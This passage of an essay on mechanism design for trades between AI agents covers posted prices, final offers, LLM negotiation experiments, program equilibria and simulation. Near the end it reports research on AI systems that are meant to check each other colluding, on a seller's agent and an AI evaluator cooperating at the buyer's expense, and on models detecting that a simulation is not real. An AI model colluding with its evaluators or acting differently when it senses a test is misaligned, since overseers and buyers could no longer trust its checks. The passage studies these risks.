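4. The mediator therefore has to add at least 40 of its own money.

The rule avoids this subsidy only if the highest cost at which it allows trade is no higher than the lowest value at which it allows trade. A single price between the two then permits all the same trades.

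When the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best price is 1/2. The agents trade if the value is above 1/2 and the cost is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. In those trades the value exceeds the cost by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of the 1/6 available. The best unsubsidised mechanism that relies on the agents' beliefs achieves 84 percent, about 9 percentage points more than the price of 1/2, which does not rely on them.

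The two approaches prevent different trades. On the scale from 0 to 200, a posted price of 100 prevents a trade between a seller whose cost is 110 and a buyer whose value is 180, which the midpoint procedure would have allowed. But the posted price allows a trade between a seller whose cost is 90 and a buyer whose value is 110, which the midpoint procedure would have prevented.

A posted price spares the agents from modelling each other, but the marketplace's operator has to model all of them to choose the price well. A price of 40 would secure only 48 percent of the full gain, and a price of 20 only 27 percent. Hartline points out that a price set without knowledge of the market guarantees no share of the gain, and that in some markets even the best single price secures almost none of it.

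If the operator knows nothing about the market, it can pick one agent at random to make a final offer, which the other accepts or refuses. This relies on the agents' own beliefs and always secures at least half of what the best unsubsidised mechanism could, because an agent does at least as well by making the final offer as under any other rule, and each agent makes it half the time.

In the uniform case, final offers secure 75 percent of the full gain, the same as the best posted price. Final offers have an advantage when the market changes. Suppose the costs and values for a new service lie between 0 and 40. A posted price of 100 would produce no trades, while agents that knew the new range would still secure 75 percent of the full gain by making final offers.

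### When agents are wrong about each other

Mistaken beliefs can save deals, as they did when Crawford's two traders each expected the other to be naive. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) finds that a mediator usually cannot exploit such mistakes to get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

Naive traders in the midpoint procedure expect every price from 0 to 200 to be equally likely. A naive buyer with a value of 100 bids 67, which is no higher than the lowest price any naive seller asks, so the buyer almost never trades. If it posed as a buyer with a value of 150, it would bid 100 and could buy at a profit from any seller with a cost below 50. A naive buyer doesn't notice this opportunity, so a mediator could use a rule that rewards lying as long as every agent is too naive to lie.

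But a buyer that expects a naive seller would bid 89 instead of 67 and trade with sellers whose costs are below 33. Whether the same value and cost lead to a deal could then depend on how far the buyer reasons. Rubbini proves that, under a wide range of theories about how agents form beliefs, any rule that produces the same result whatever the agents believe must also give them an incentive to be honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore still applies.

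The theorem has exceptions, but none clearly helps with the dataset trade. One involves "cursed" agents, which underestimate how much another agent's behaviour reveals about what it knows. The theorem still holds for them when each agent knows its own value, so the exception matters only when one doesn't, for example because the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the data. Another involves agents that assume everyone's values resemble their own, but Rubbini's proof needs at least three agents.

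A designer has more freedom if they only require every worthwhile trade to happen and let the price vary with the agents' beliefs. According to Rubbini, Terri Kneeland showed in 2022 that this can allow efficient trade without a subsidy. It works because the two agents can expect different outcomes, so it fails once both predict the outcome correctly.

### How well language models bargain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested language models in a negotiation between a seller, who could produce goods for 30 each, and a buyer, who could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

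In the core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and secured 95.4 percent of the possible gain, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. With delay counted as a loss, they kept only 66 percent of the gain, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium. Two programs can complete a round in seconds, so delay may matter much less in practice.

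Both sides in the experiment knew that the goods cost 30 and sold for 60, so they could be sure that a worthwhile deal existed. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is about trades in which the agents can't be sure of this, so the high success rate does not contradict it.

The models also did not follow the equilibrium strategies. Sellers that made the opening offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two demand levels. An equilibrium offer would have tested which kind of buyer they faced. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended to have low demand, but they did this least when delay reduced their payoff most, which is when, in theory, they should bluff most. Mechanisms that depend on equilibrium play may therefore work less well with these agents than their proofs suggest.

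The three weakest models made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, although their instructions forbade such deals. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle three and zero for the strongest three. A principal can prevent these deals without a third party by using a simple program to calculate the profit before the agent signs.

The division of the gain depended on which models were bargaining. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 34 percent of the gain against GPT-5.2 but only 21 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models will divide the gain differently, but a seller could still benefit from knowing which model it faces. A posted price would remove that benefit, because every buyer would pay the same.

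### Agents that read or simulate each other

Agents could also try to inspect each other instead of using a third party. In 2004, Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2, and a player that switches to a different program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The rule is essentially the one his mediator follows, but the players run it themselves.

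*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves more generally that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. For the dataset, these outcomes include an honest trade at any price from 60 to 180. The commitments prevent cheating, but the agents still have to agree on one of those prices.

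Hidden limits also remain a problem. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, such commitments can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result therefore still applies unless the agents can prove their limits, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure.

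The exact-copy rule is also fragile, because two programs that differ only by a comment would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes sturdier programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Two of these programs do cooperate with each other, although the rule seems circular. The explanation is Löb's theorem, which shows that if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

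*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses another design, a program that cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and responds to its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends. With a 5 percent chance of stopping at each step, it runs through 20 programs on average. If the program responds by copying the simulated move, an opponent that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.1, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

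*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that simulation can help even if only one side can do it and has to pay for it. Suppose the buyer in the dataset trade must pay first but can spend 5 to simulate the seller. If the buyer always simulated, sellers would never cheat, so the buyer would have a reason to skip the simulation and save the 5. In the equilibrium with trade, the buyer simulates 60 percent of the time and the seller cheats 5 percent of the time. The buyer gains 71 on average and the seller 40. The buyer would do better with a perfect escrow if the buyer's share of the fee were less than 9.

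When simulation costs less, the seller cheats less often, but the buyer doesn't simulate more often. At a cost of 1, the buyer would still simulate 60 percent of the time, while the seller would cheat only 1 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that low-cost simulation can benefit both sides whenever distrust of the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation.

In other cases, simulation harms both sides. In one of their examples, two partners could start a business, but one could use a simulation to learn the other's password and steal the profits. The other expects this and refuses to join. The dataset seller faces a similar risk, because a simulation that shows it will deliver might also show that it would accept 61.

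Randomness can also make simulation useless. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, considered agents whose random choices the simulator can't predict. The dataset seller could use a program that delivers only 56 percent of the time. A buyer that had simulated it would still pay, because it would expect a small gain from the trade, but that gain would not cover the 5 it spent on simulating. A buyer that foresees this doesn't simulate, so the trade fails. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

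Simulation becomes useful again if the buyer has a safer way to trade. In the paper's example, the buyer is an investor with an option that halves the profit but cuts what the other side's robot could steal by three quarters. To win the full investment, the robot then has to be honest about 88 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The added honesty leaves the investor enough profit to pay for a cheap simulation.

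Agents don't need a mediator if they run short, predictable programs and each knows that the code it has read is the code the other will run. Knowing this often requires a third party. A seller could show the buyer one program and run another, so the buyer might want a trusted execution environment (TEE) to confirm which one is running. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proposes that both agents watch simulations of their own interaction before they act, but a shared device has to run the simulations.

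### Why a neural network is harder to read

The programs in these proofs are only a few lines long, yet *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes the outcomes of their interactions as counterintuitive and poorly understood. For example, one program defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, and another cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when these two play each other.

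Nobody knows how to prove from a large language model's billions of parameters that an agent will deliver a clean dataset. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and everything it has read during the task, so a proof about the model alone would not be enough. The model's owner may want to keep the model secret, and the principal has good reason to hide instructions that contain its price limit.

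Simulating the seller's model is easier than proving something about it, but the buyer would still need access to the model and its instructions. The simulation is also misleading if the model can tell that it isn't in a real sale. Kovařík and colleagues warn that hiding this from agents may become difficult as they grow more capable.

Partial information may still be useful. If two agents know that they run on the same model, for instance, each could test how a copy of itself would act in the other's position. Duclaux and colleagues found that simple programs with limited information about each other cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when transparency was higher. They regard this as a danger because cooperation in their study represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. A seller's agent and an AI evaluator that could read each other might likewise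 cooperate at the buyer's expense.

### Modelling the third party instead

A mediator can be much easier to inspect than the agents that use it. The mediator for the prisoner's dilemma needs only a few lines of code, and two agents that cannot read each other's networks can both read those lines. Agents can also reuse what they learn about a third party. If a thousand agents all rely on the same three evaluators, each agent has to study only those three instead of 999 other agents.

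The saving is smaller if the evaluator is a language model. The agents then need to know how often it accepts bad work and rejects good work, and Li's results show that these rates can depend on who did the work. They also need to know who owns the evaluator and how large a bribe would corrupt it. An error in any of these estimates affects every trade that uses the evaluator, whereas misjudging a seller affects only trades with that seller.

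Buyers and sellers will also disagree about which evaluator to use. Suppose a lenient evaluator wrongly rejects 5 percent of good files and a strict one wrongly rejects 30 percent. Suppose also that rejections are final, as in a simple escrow. At a price of 100, a seller that does careful work gains 35 on average with the lenient evaluator and 10 with the strict one. The buyer, which keeps a copy of the file either way, gains 85 with the lenient evaluator and 110 with the strict one. Choosing the strict evaluator therefore transfers an average of 25 from the seller to the buyer, much as a price cut would.

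If both agents know these error rates, they can agree on the strict evaluator and raise the price to compensate the seller. If only the buyer knows them, it can propose the strict evaluator at the usual price and hope the seller accepts. Each agent again has to predict what the other knows and will accept, and either might gain by committing first to its preferred evaluator.

A marketplace can avoid this bargaining by naming the same evaluator for every trade, much as it could post a single price. Agents must then accept that evaluator or not trade, so some worthwhile trades will fail because one side needs a different evaluator. Agents still have to choose a marketplace, but they can choose once for many trades.
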